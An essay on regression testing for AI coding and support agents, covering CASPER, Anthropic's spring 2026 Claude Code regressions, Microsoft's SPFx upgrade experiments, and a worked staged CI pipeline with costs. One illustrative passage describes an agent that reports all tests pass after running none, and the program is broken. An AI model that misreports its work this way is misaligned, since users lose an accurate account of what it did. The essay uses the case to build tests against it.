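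A team can test a gate by planting faults. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) describes two damaged prompts for a system that handles tickets, tested on two sets of 60 samples. One prompt lacked important safety rules, and the share of replies that complied with policy fell by 97 and 93 percentage points. The other changed how the system routed tickets, and compliance fell by eight and two points. The gate blocked both prompts on both sets. But a two-point drop on 60 samples is about one ticket, so a gate this strict may also block harmless edits.

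### CASPER and choosing tests after a change

A subset chosen in advance stays the same whether a team edits a prompt or replaces the model. The team could save more by running only the tests that a particular change is likely to break, but these are hard to predict. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared small open models with their successors and looked for signals that the newer model would get a question wrong when the older one had gotten it right. The newer model's confidence was a useful signal for multiple-choice questions and simpler math, but other signals helped more often with harder math and code. Most of the signals require running the new model on the question, so a team cannot use them to decide which questions to skip.

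*CASPER*, from August 2026, accepts some of this cost. The method works with slices, the groups of similar cases that Ma and colleagues recommended, and tries to find the slices that a change has damaged. It doesn't read the edit itself, but infers the effect from how the agent behaves afterwards:

1. The old version runs the whole benchmark, and a program extracts ten measurements from each transcript, such as the share of steps spent on testing.
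2. A search algorithm groups tasks with similar measurements and the same result, either mostly passes or mostly failures.
3. The changed version runs one to four tasks from every slice.
4. A classifier predicts which slices have become worse, and the method ranks those first, with the largest changes in behavior at the top.

The developers then run or investigate the slices in that order. The evaluation used SWE-bench Verified and four changes to mini-SWE-agent, a small open-source coding agent. The last column shows how much better CASPER's order was than a random one, depending on how many tasks it ran from each slice.

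| Change | Tasks solved, before and after | Slices that became worse | Improvement over random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions for submitting work | 56.4%, 50.6% | 28 of 52 | 34–49% |
| Tool calls instead of commands written as text | 37.8%, 62.4% | 12 of 60 | 27–44% |
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4%, 63.4% | 13 of 52 | 8–37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.4%, 76.8% | 7 of 52 | 14–46% |

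The second change raised the total by almost 25 points, but 12 slices got worse. Some of these regressions may be due to chance. A slice counts as worse if even one more task fails than before, and in most slices the old version had either passed nearly all the tasks or failed nearly all of them. If it had passed every task in a slice, chance could only lower the score. Results can vary between runs even at temperature 0, which the researchers used.

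The ranking is also far from perfect. Its score is the area under a curve that shows how many of the damaged slices a developer has found after checking a given share of the list. CASPER scored 0.47 to 0.61, and random order scored 0.40 to 0.45. Half the slices in each comparison were damaged, so a perfect ranking would score about 0.75.

CASPER's savings are limited. Running four tasks from each of 52 slices takes 208 runs, about as many as She and Lin's 200-question subset, and the developers still have to check the slices at the top of the list. Running one task from each slice takes only 52 runs but ranks the slices less well for every change in the table. One of the ten measurements also requires a known solution, so that its files can be compared with those the agent edited, and a team's own tasks may not have one.

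CASPER could also miss the fault with the closing dates. It groups tasks by how the agent worked on them, not by the data they need, so the three questions could be in three different slices, and the sample might include none of them. When a tool changes, a team can select questions more directly by searching the transcripts of the last full run for every question that used the tool. If the change affects only closing dates, the search finds three questions, and adding them to the fixed subset increases the run by less than 1% of the benchmark. This doesn't work for an edit to the system prompt, because the agent reads that prompt before every question.

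## Claude Code in spring 2026 and changes that passed their tests

A team that runs its whole suite after every change can still miss a regression if the suite doesn't cover the tasks or conditions in which the agent got worse. This happened to Anthropic between March 4 and April 16, 2026, when it released three changes that made its coding agent, Claude Code, worse for some users. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, dated April 23, explains how each change got past the tests. All three were in the harness or its settings, so programs that called the same models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

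| Change | Aim | Evidence before release | Effect on users | How Anthropic found the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort (March 4 to April 7) | Shorter waits | Slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks | The agent seemed less intelligent | Users said they preferred the higher setting |
| Removal of old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour (March 26 to April 10) | A quicker, cheaper return to an old session | Passes in code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and internal use | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices | More than a week of investigation |
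| Length limits in the system prompt (April 16 to 20) | Less text from a wordy new model | Weeks of testing without a regression | Worse code | Removing prompt lines one at a time, with more evaluations |

The changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it could not tell the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its staff's use reproduced the problems.

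Transcripts gave a clearer signal. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's independent audit of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, which found that the agent had shifted from researching before it edited to editing first. A team could track this shift without waiting for a test to fail, but it doesn't identify a cause, since either less thinking or lost reasoning could produce it.

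### A loss that the evaluations measured

Claude Opus 4.6 arrived in Claude Code in February with reasoning effort set to high by default, and it sometimes thought for so long that the interface appeared frozen. Users had also complained that the agent consumed too many tokens per task, according to Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code (Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic's internal evaluations measured a small loss of quality at medium effort, so InfoQ's conclusion that they caught none of the three problems isn't quite right. Anthropic judged the shorter waits worth the loss, and later called this the wrong tradeoff.

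A small drop in the average success rate can be a large drop for some users. Suppose a suite has 90 easy tasks that the agent always solves and ten hard ones, and lower effort cuts its success rate on the hard ones from 60% to 30%. The overall success rate falls only from 96% to 93%, but someone who uses the agent mainly for hard work sees it fail much more often. A suite with no hard tasks would show no loss. In *Effort is not a difficulty setting*, Saxton (2026) ran one model at low, medium and high effort on a small coding task and ten math and counting problems. All 18 runs got full marks, and the only difference Saxton could find was that high effort took longer, so a team with only these results would choose the lowest setting.

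Users could also have raised the effort themselves. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) quotes a March 6 post by Cherny that explains how. Anthropic added a startup notice and a selector to make the setting more visible, but most users stayed on the medium default, so it determined the quality they got.

### Reasoning lost after an idle hour

Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning with each request, so the reasons for its previous edits and tool calls stay in context. To make this cheaper, Anthropic caches the conversation between requests, but the cache expires after a period of inactivity. In an extreme case Cherny described, a user returns to a 900,000-token conversation after an hour, and the next message uses a significant share of the user's allowance.

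Anthropic planned to drop old reasoning once, when the user came back, and then keep the history as usual. Because of a bug, the harness also dropped reasoning on every later turn and kept only the most recent block. This invented session shows the effect on a developer who returns from lunch.

| Message after the break | Reasoning since the break that the model should see | Reasoning since the break that it sees |
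|---|---|---|
| 1. "Why are the dates in the export wrong?" | None yet | None yet |
| 2. "Fix it." | From message 1 | From message 1 |
| 3. "Now add a test." | From messages 1 and 2 | From message 2 |
| 4. "Clean up the code." | From messages 1, 2 and 3 | From message 3 |

Suppose the model works out while answering message 1 that a mobile app depends on the shared date parser, so it puts its fix elsewhere. At message 4, its context still includes the edit but not the reason for it, so it may move the fix into the parser and break the app.

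The first two rows are the same with and without the bug, so the most obvious test of the new feature would pass even with the bug present. That test would leave a session idle, send one message and confirm that the old reasoning was gone. A test that detects the bug needs an idle hour, several more messages, and a check that depends on the missing reasoning.

A test with a simulated clock could have found the fault in a fraction of a second, without a model. It would move the clock forward 61 minutes, send three messages with scripted replies, and check that the last request contains all the reasoning since that break. A longer end-to-end test would not have helped, because an agent can work on a hard task for three hours without ever being idle.

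A test suite covers idle sessions only if somebody thinks to include them. These sessions were ordinary use for some people, though Anthropic calls them a corner case. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, counted 11 idle sessions he had open and estimated that he spent more of his prompting time in them than in new ones. Usage logs could have shown how common such sessions were before anyone chose the test cases.

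Testing every state is impossible, since even ten on/off conditions have 1,024 combinations. *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026) recommends property tests for cases that people overlook. The developer writes a rule that should always hold, and a library generates thousands of inputs to try to break it. Here, the rule could be that reasoning since the last break never disappears, and the library would generate sessions with random messages, tool calls and pauses. But a developer who never thinks of pauses won't include them. Osmani still recommends end-to-end tests to a team that can invest in only one kind of test. That is reasonable advice for most features, but end-to-end tests alone would not have been enough for this one.

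Two unrelated experiments hid the bug from Anthropic's staff. One changed how messages queue and ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displays reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so the team missed it even when testing external builds.

The change also raised the cost it was meant to reduce. Each time the harness dropped reasoning, the new request missed the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their limits sooner than expected. A chart of cache misses in resumed sessions might have exposed the bug before anyone understood why Claude Code was forgetful.

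### A 25-word limit

Opus 4.7 is wordier than its predecessor. According to Anthropic, this makes it smarter on hard problems but uses more output tokens. While preparing Claude Code for the new model, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final responses to at most 100 words unless the task required more detail.

The quickest way to test such a line is to count words. The figures below are invented, except for the size of the drop in the last row, which is similar to the drop Anthropic later found.

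| Measurement | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Texts between tool calls with at most 25 words | 30% | 95% |
| Output tokens per task | 6,000 | 4,500 |
| Tasks solved | 80% | 77% |

The change would look like a clear success in a length check, which covers only the first row, and in a cost report. Both measurements would be correct, because the model did become briefer and cheaper, but neither can show that it also became worse at the work.

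Anthropic does not explain why brevity hurt. One plausible reason is that the text between tool calls stays in the conversation, where the model can use it later. For the next ten steps, "The mobile app also uses this parser, so I'll change the export code instead" is a much more useful note than "Fixing the export."

Anthropic had tested the line internally for several weeks, and none of the evaluations it ran showed a regression. They were the right kind of test, but they evidently didn't include the tasks on which the line made performance worse.

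### Removing prompt lines one at a time

Anthropic found the damage through ablation, which means removing one part of a system and measuring what changes. To ablate a 40-line system prompt, a team runs its evaluations once with the whole prompt and then 40 more times, leaving out a different line each time. If the score rises by three points without line 17, that line was lowering it by about three points when used with the other 39.

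The length limits shipped on the same day as Opus 4.7, so gains from the new model could have hidden the damage from the limits. Ablation separates the two effects by keeping the model fixed.

Anthropic also ran a broader set of evaluations this time, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The added evaluations probably mattered more than the method. The earlier set had shown no regression with the line in place, so removing it would presumably have left those scores unchanged.

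When many lines are tested on many evaluations, some drops will appear by chance. At a 5% significance level, testing 40 harmless lines would produce two false alarms on average. Anthropic doesn't say how many evaluations or trials it ran, but a drop for both models on the same evaluation is less likely to be chance than a drop for one. Detecting a three-point drop in an ablation can also take well over a thousand paired tasks for each line.

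Ablating one line at a time can miss effects that depend on several lines. If two lines both ask for short answers, removing either one may change nothing. Anthropic attributes the damage to the length limits "in combination with other prompt changes". Testing the removal of every pair of lines in a 40-line prompt would take another 780 versions.

The same difficulty affects a claim that InfoQ repeats from Reddit. A user reported that instructions to be brief were still in the prompt after Anthropic's fix, and that a script to counteract them improved the agent's output. InfoQ takes the improvement as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. But the script targeted five failure modes, so any part of it could have caused the improvement. The user would have to remove the parts one at a time to find out which ones helped.

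### What Anthropic changed afterwards

Anthropic announced these remedies:

- More of its staff will use the exact public build of Claude Code, not the version for testing new features.
- Its automated code reviewer will get improvements and access to additional repositories.
- Every change to the system prompt will go through a broad suite of evaluations for each model, and ablations will continue.
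- New tools will make prompt changes easier to review, and new written guidance covers restricting model-specific changes to the intended model.
- Any change that could make the agent less intelligent will get a broader suite, a soak period (a trial period before full release) and a gradual rollout.

The remedies for prompts directly address the third problem. Those for the second address it less directly, and the list includes no test of resumed sessions, although Anthropic may have added one when it fixed the bug. The main evidence that better code review would help is a single retrospective test, in which Anthropic gave its reviewer the pull requests that had introduced the bug, along with the related repositories. Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic doesn't report how often the reviewer flags harmless changes.

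Later reports give encouraging results for code but little information about the agent's quality. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, describes a team that reduces human review time as far as it can without raising the number of reverts or incidents. According to paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled from June to September, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. If merges had exactly doubled and the revert rate had fallen by exactly 40%, the number of reverts would still have risen by 20%. The figures also have no baseline from the spring, and the team reverts a change only after somebody notices a fault. paddo objects that every automated reviewer in the process is Claude. In paddo's own logs, a second model found a serious bug in 29 of 51 cases where Claude had already passed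 the change.

A much larger prompt change followed in July. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the team removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newer models, with "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". For example, the team replaced an instruction to write no comments by default with one to match the surrounding code. The team had read transcripts in which such rules conflicted with each other and with users' requests. A stronger model plausibly needs fewer rules, but the evaluations could miss harm on tasks they don't cover, and Anthropic had similar evidence for the length limits in April. Removing many lines at once also makes a harmful deletion harder to detect, because gains from the other deletions can offset it in the results.

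Users can now run a simple ablation of their own. Anthropic's *Test plugins with evals* documents a command that runs a set of cases against a plugin (an add-on for Claude Code) and compares the results with a baseline without the plugin. A team can use the score as a gate in CI.

### More use of the right tool, worse upgrades

In Microsoft's experiments with an agent that upgrades SharePoint Framework projects, a narrow measurement improved while performance on the whole task got worse. The SharePoint Framework is a toolkit for extending SharePoint sites. An existing command-line tool generates the changes that each upgrade needs, and a tip in the documentation recommended it. Microsoft's *How to test agent experience changes without shipping them* (2026) reports that the agent read the page but ignored the tip in every run.

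Microsoft's follow-up post, *Behind SPFx Dev Skills* (2026), describes how GitHub Copilot Chat, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, upgraded the same project five times. The project built and ran every time, but only 34 of 50 checks on dependencies (the packages a project needs) and 38 of 85 on configuration passed. All five upgrades would have passed a suite that tested only whether the project worked. When the researchers told the agent to use the command-line tool, the scores rose to 50 of 50 and 83 of 85, so getting the agent to choose the tool unprompted seemed a sensible goal.

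One idea was to remove the links to a step-by-step guide for manual upgrades, which the agent could follow instead of using the tool. After the change, the agent used the tool in one of five runs, up from none, but dependency accuracy fell from 34 of 50 to 18 of 50. In the other four runs it still upgraded by hand, now without the guide. If the run that used the tool got all ten of its dependencies right, the other four got only eight of 40 right, or 20%, compared with 68% before. The increase in tool use could easily be chance, since if the change had no effect, a single use in ten runs would be equally likely to fall in either group of five.

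The researchers also tried adding a warning that editing the package file by hand would cause build failures. They gave the agent altered web pages through a proxy, a program that intercepts the agent's web requests, without publishing those pages. The table gives the number of runs that used the tool.

| Text on the page | With the step-by-step guide | Without the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Tip only | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
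| Tip and warning | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

If the team had tested one edit at a time, it would have rejected both, because neither the warning nor the removal did much alone. Together, the two edits changed every run. Five runs per version are enough to show a difference that large. If the edits had no effect and five of the ten runs used the tool, all five would fall in the edited group by chance only 1 time in 252.

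The team kept the guide because human readers still needed it, but rewrote it to explain what changes in an upgrade and to direct readers to the tool for making those changes. With the warning and the rewritten guide, the agent used the tool in all five runs and passed all 85 configuration checks.

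## A pipeline that uses both, worked with numbers

Suppose a company sells a coding agent that fixes bugs and updates packages in customers' repositories. Its developers make 30 commits (saved changes to the code) a day. Four of these are risky, meaning they change a prompt, a tool, the model or the loop that runs the agent. The team has 200 prompt checks that cost 1 cent each and 60 real tasks, which it runs five times each at $2 a trial. These figures are illustrative, as are the time limits, rollout sizes and success rates below.

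### Five stages

| Stage | Trigger | Time limit | Grader | Effect of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed replies and prompt checks | Every commit | 10 minutes | Code | Blocks the merge |
| Behavioral tests | Risky commits | 15 minutes | Code that reads the tool calls | Stable tests block, the rest report |
| Real tasks | Risky commits, every night, before a release | 2 hours | The repository's own tests, plus an LLM judge for code quality | Reports on commits and at night, blocks a release |
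| Gradual rollout | A release | One day at 5% of users, one day at 25% | Error rates and how often users undo the agent's edits | Stops the rollout and restores the old version |
| Monitoring | Continuous | None | An LLM judge on a sample of runs, some of which people also read | Reports |

The cheap stages come first so that the team doesn't spend $600 running real tasks on a version that can't produce valid JSON. Microsoft's training module *Build regression testing pipelines to detect agent drift* uses the same order. It starts with 20 to 30 basic cases that should always pass, which take five minutes, and runs the full set of 400, which takes 45 minutes, only if those pass. Vercel's *Agents are users, so your software needs evals* sorts tests by the number of model calls they need (none, one, or several) and recommends using the lowest level that can catch the problem.

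Results on real tasks vary too much from run to run for every failure to block a release, so the team uses two thresholds. Suppose each task normally succeeds in 95% of trials. The nightly report flags any task that succeeds at most twice in five trials. With 60 tasks, chance alone would trigger a flag about one night in 15. The release gate blocks only if a task succeeds at most once in five, which would happen by chance in about one run in 550. If a task's true success rate has dropped to 20%, the nightly report flags it 94% of the time and the gate blocks the release 74% of the time. The team releases only commits that have had a nightly run, so the release gate needs no extra runs.

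The rollout covers conditions that no test includes. If the agent does 10,000 jobs a day, giving the new version to 5% of users for one day provides 500 jobs, enough to detect a drop of about five percentage points in the share of edits that users keep. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS06-BP01 Design multi-layered testing frameworks* recommends an earlier step called shadow testing, in which the new version receives copies of real requests but users never see its answers. To shadow test a coding agent, you would need a copy of each repository. Shadow testing also works poorly beyond the first reply, because users respond to what the live version wrote.

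Stopping a rollout helps only if the team can restore the old version. AWS's *Testing, evaluation, and validation frameworks* warns that teams often document a rollback procedure but never rehearse it, then discover missing permissions or mismatched prompts and tools during their first real incident.

### What the stages cost

One run of the prompt checks costs 200 × $0.01, or $2. One run of the real tasks costs 60 × 5 × $2, or $600.

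| Policy | Prompt checks per day | Real tasks per day | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on every commit | 30 × $2 = $60 | 30 × $600 = $18,000 | $18,060 |
| Real tasks nightly and on four risky commits | 30 × $2 = $60 | 5 × $600 = $3,000 | $3,060 |
| Real tasks nightly only | 30 × $2 = $60 | 1 × $600 = $600 | $660 |

The staged policy saves 83%. Running 25 behavioral tests three times each on the four risky commits, at 10 cents a run, adds only $30 a day to the total.

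Most of the remaining cost comes from the risky commits, at $2,400 a day. Running only 20 of the 60 tasks on each would reduce the total to $1,460 a day. The 20 should represent the whole suite because, as She and Lin point out, you can't tell directly from a change to an agent which questions it will affect.

The other 26 commits merge without being tested on a real task, so a regression in one of them stays in the shared code for half a day on average before the nightly run. But a two-hour wait on every commit would change how people work. AWS's *From AI agent prototype to product* describes a team whose tests could take 20 minutes to set up and another 10 to 20 to run. The team found that with waits like that, developers settle for one passing test and combine several changes into one, which makes it harder to tell which change had an effect.

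### Finding the guilty commit by halving

Suppose the nightly run flags one task, and 30 commits have merged since the last good night. The team can find the guilty commit by testing the middle one, discarding the half that cannot contain the fault, and repeating. If the guilty commit is number 19, the search goes like this:

| Commit tested | Result | Remaining suspects |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Pass | 16 to 30 |
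| 22 | Fail | 16 to 22 |
| 18 | Pass | 19 to 22 |
| 20 | Fail | 19 and 20 |
| 19 | Fail | 19 |

Searching thirty suspects takes at most five steps, and each step needs to run only the task that failed. Ten trials of that task cost $20, so five steps cost $100. Running all the real tasks at each step would cost $3,000, as much as a normal day of running them.

A single trial per step would be cheaper still, but one lucky pass on a bad commit would send the search into the wrong half. With ten trials per step, the team can count a commit as bad if five or fewer succeed. If the success rate has dropped from 95% to 20%, the chance that this rule misjudges a commit in any of the five steps is at most about 3%. If the rate has dropped only to 60%, the team needs 30 trials per step for the same reliability, and the search costs $300.

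Before starting, the team should spend another $40 to run the task ten times on last night's good commit and ten times on tonight's. If both now pass, the alarm was probably due to chance. If both fail, the cause is a change outside the repository.

Halving also assumes that every commit before the one that caused the failure passes and every later one fails, which *BISCEPTER* (2026) calls the standard monotonicity assumption. Agents can violate this assumption. If commit 8 adds an instruction to give shorter answers and commit 19 removes an example, and only the two together cause the failure, the search will identify only commit 19. A developer who reverts it will stop the failure but may never learn that commit 8 contributed.

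The steps have to run one after another, so if each takes 40 minutes, the search lasts more than three hours. Testing all 29 commits between the first and the last in parallel would take 40 minutes but cost $580, which may be worthwhile on the morning of a release.

### When two layers catch more than one

Suppose the prompt checks catch 50 of every 100 regressions and the real tasks catch 60. Together they catch between 60 and 100, depending on the overlap. They catch 60 if the real tasks catch every regression that the prompt checks catch, and all 100 if only 10 regressions are caught by both. If the two suites catch regressions independently, both miss 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, and together they catch 80.

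The last column assumes that, within each row, the two suites catch regressions independently. This is unlikely if the team wrote both suites from the same list of past failures, because both will then do well on regressions that resemble those failures and poorly on new ones. Independence also fails if each suite catches what the other misses. For example, if a harness retries malformed replies, the real tasks can pass despite format faults that the prompt tests catch.

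| Kind of regression | Number | Caught by prompt checks | Caught by real tasks | Caught by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both suites from the same past failures** | | | | |
| Similar to a past failure | 50 | 45 | 48 | 50 |
| New | 50 | 5 | 12 | 16 |
| **Suites with different strengths** | | | | |
| Format faults | 40 | 38 | 6 | 38 |
| Faults in the work itself | 60 | 12 | 54 | 55 |

In both cases, one suite catches 50 regressions and the other catches 60. Together they catch about 66 in the first case and 93 in the second, so the second layer catches either six extra regressions or 33. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, reached the same general conclusion for ordinary software, that the value of combining methods depends on the dependence between them as well as on how good each one is.

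Anthropic compares layers of evaluation to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice can stop a failure that slipped through a hole in another. This works only if the holes are in different places. To check, the team can record which layers caught each regression, including those that only users noticed. If the prompt tests and the end-to-end evaluation nearly always catch or miss the same regressions, new tests should come from a different source, such as a random sample of customers' requests.

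### From a complaint to a one-cent test

A customer asks the agent to update a date library in a repository that contains two programs in separate folders. The agent runs the tests from the top folder, where the test runner finds none. It reports that all tests pass, but one of the programs no longer starts.

The team first turns this into a real task. It saves the repository as it was before the run, or builds a small imitation if the customer's code must stay private. The customer's request becomes the prompt, and the grader runs the tests in both folders. A developer adds a reference solution. The current agent fails six of ten trials.

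The transcripts show that in every failed trial, the model treated the line "0 tests run" as a success. A smaller test can reproduce that mistake with one model call. It supplies the conversation up to that line and fails if the model's next step is a final report. If the team also changes the test tool to return an error when it finds no tests, a replayed test can check that fix without a live model.

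*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) automates this last kind of test. Its program records an incident, then replays part of it and runs the rest with new code. In one of the paper's six simulated incidents, an agent that should sell about $1,000 of stock sells 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The test replays the model's order and runs the repaired tool, which should refuse the order. If the test also replayed the tool's old answer, it would fail even after the repair, because the new code would never run. The six tests take 3.6 milliseconds in total.

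These tests are fast, but their coverage is narrow. Chawla and Koul altered the repaired tools in 192 small ways, and their tests detected 51 of the changes. No test made from the same recordings could have detected 110 of the 141 they missed, because each recording contains only one input. For the same reason, a test built on "0 tests run" may not help when the runner prints "12 tests skipped". The team should therefore keep the real task, which can fail for causes nobody has isolated yet.

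A team can also overfit its fix to the complaint. AWS's team found that developers tend to change prompts and tools until one or two failing scenarios pass, without considering the wider effect. As with the weather test, the team making the fix should keep a few related tasks hidden, such as a repository with three programs.

### When to retire a test

In this pipeline, a real task costs $10 per run and runs five times a day, or about $1,500 a month. A prompt check costs about $9 a month. Retiring a real task therefore saves a meaningful amount of money, while the main benefit of retiring a prompt check is that the team has one fewer check to keep track of.

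Some tests should be deleted immediately, such as those for a feature that no longer exists, a rule the company has changed, or a tool a better model doesn't need. Chawla and Koul's program flags a recording for replacement if the new code calls a replayed step more or fewer times than before.

A test that always passes is a harder case. Anthropic's course page says that as models improve, some cases stop distinguishing good agents from bad ones, but the approach it describes also keeps every incident's test permanently. A year without a failure is weak evidence that a test is useless, since the fault it guards against may be rare. A compromise is to run such a task weekly, which cuts its cost to about $43 a month. AWS recommends reviewing the scenarios every quarter, which is a convenient time to make these decisions.

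### Models that change without a commit

The provider of a hosted model can change it without touching the team's repository, so a pipeline that runs only when somebody commits code will not detect the change. Bhardwaj gives the example of a support agent that routes 93% of tickets correctly on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, after a silent model update. These figures are illustrative, but the earlier measurements of GPT-4 show that updates can cause a drop this large.

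The nightly run catches large changes of this kind. For faster warning, the team can send the 200 prompt checks to the live model every hour, which costs $48 a day. The checks must make new calls rather than reuse recorded replies. The team can then run the failed task on last night's good commit, as it does before the halving search, to tell whether the model or the code changed.

Besides the model, the tools and the LLM judge can also change. In Microsoft's training module, the agent of a sample company called Adventure Works drops from 82% to 77% of tasks completed over ten days because the product catalog has begun to limit requests. Microsoft's November 2026 guide to improving agents in production advises ruling out tool outages, a new mix of requests and an updated grader before changing the agent. To check for an updated grader, the team can have the judge grade last month's transcripts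 again, which requires no new agent runs. If the new scores are lower than the original ones, the judge has changed.

Sampling live traffic covers requests that no test suite includes. The training module samples 1% of conversations, about 10,000 a day for its imaginary company, and tracks a seven-day average. The average smooths out noise but reacts slowly. If the success rate drops by four points overnight, the average doesn't trigger a two-point alarm until the fourth day. For a company with 1,000 conversations a day, a 1% sample is ten conversations, which is too few to show a trend but a good number for someone to read.

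### Advice from four companies

| Publisher | When to run the tests | Example of a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Nightly, and when the agent's instruction files or the tests change | Every task passes, though a team may set a lower bar |
| Microsoft | On every version that is a candidate for deployment | Task completion at most two points below the baseline, and at most five for any one type of request |
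| AWS | The full suite on every commit | Every layer must pass |
| Google | On every pull request | A mean score of at least 4 out of 5 |

AWS's rule would cost the invented company $18,060 a day. It suits agents with short, cheap tasks, because at 5 cents a trial the same rule would cost $510 a day. AWS also recommends matching the amount of review to the risk of each change, which is closer to the staged pipeline.

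Anthropic's example threshold would be hard to meet with results as variable as Imprint's. The trigger suits a team that uses a ready-made coding agent, since the instruction files are most of what such a team can change. A team that builds its own harness would have to add the harness code to the list.

The Google example, from eliasecchig (2026), *Use your eval as a CI gate with Agents CLI*, relies on an average, which can hide failures. If 50 tasks score 5 and ten score 1, the mean is 4.33 and the run passes the gate despite the ten complete failures. Google's *Driving the Agent Quality Flywheel from Your Coding Agent* (Melnyk and Dai, 2026) partly addresses this by advising developers to trust the difference between two runs more than either score. If the previous run averaged 5, the drop to 4.33 would stand out.

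Microsoft's module compares versions this way and suggests setting the limit at twice the normal variation between runs. But a limit on each release can permit a slow decline. In the module's sample report, all eight scores are lower than the baseline, with task completion down from 82% to 80%, and the program still recommends deployment. The baseline typically comes from the version in production, so the next release could drop to 78% and also pass. After five such releases, the agent would complete 72% of tasks. Also comparing each release with a fixed older version would expose the decline.

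Another Microsoft guide, *AgentOps GenAIOps GitFlow on GitHub Actions*, allows much larger drops. By default, its comparison with recent results blocks a pull request only if a score has dropped by at least 20%. This is a second check after fixed minimum scores, so the two guides conflict less than they appear to. A third guide, *Evaluating AI Agents* (aprilk, 2026), proposes no single number and raises the threshold as the agent improves. A new feature's tests don't block changes when it passes 40% of them, but they do once it passes 90%.

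### The case for fewer tests

Both suites need upkeep. If each real task takes an hour of maintenance per quarter and each prompt check takes five minutes, the invented team spends about 77 hours a quarter, or six hours a week. That is minor for a company that spends $3,060 a day on test runs, but it is a large part of the week for two developers with a small product. If they skip it, they end up with tests that fail for reasons nobody remembers. Ghosh (2026), in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, stresses how much work it takes to define tasks that reflect expert knowledge and to score them reliably. AWS's team ranks writing realistic scenarios as the hardest part of evaluation, ahead of slow runs.

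A larger suite can also make a team overconfident. Anthropic warns that automated evaluations can create false confidence if they don't match real use, and its experience with Claude Code in April 2026 is an example. If two suites share the same gaps, passing the second reassures the team but adds little evidence. A team that has seen 260 tests pass may also read fewer transcripts. These risks are a reason to keep the rollout and monitoring stages even when every test passes, and to be suspicious of a suite that hasn't failed for months.

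Early in a project, it may not be worth building either suite yet. Anthropic says teams can get surprisingly far with manual testing, their own daily use and intuition, although it still recommends writing evaluations early. If developers rewrite the agent every week, many of this week's tests will cover behavior they are about to discard, and they will probably notice any serious fault the next time they use the agent.

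Even then, a handful of tasks costs little. Google's *Evaluation Guide* suggests starting with one or two cases, and aprilk suggests five. Five tasks at $2 each cost $10, and a developer can run them by hand before showing the agent to anyone. According to Anthropic, this stops being enough when users say the agent has become worse after a change and the team can only guess whether it has.
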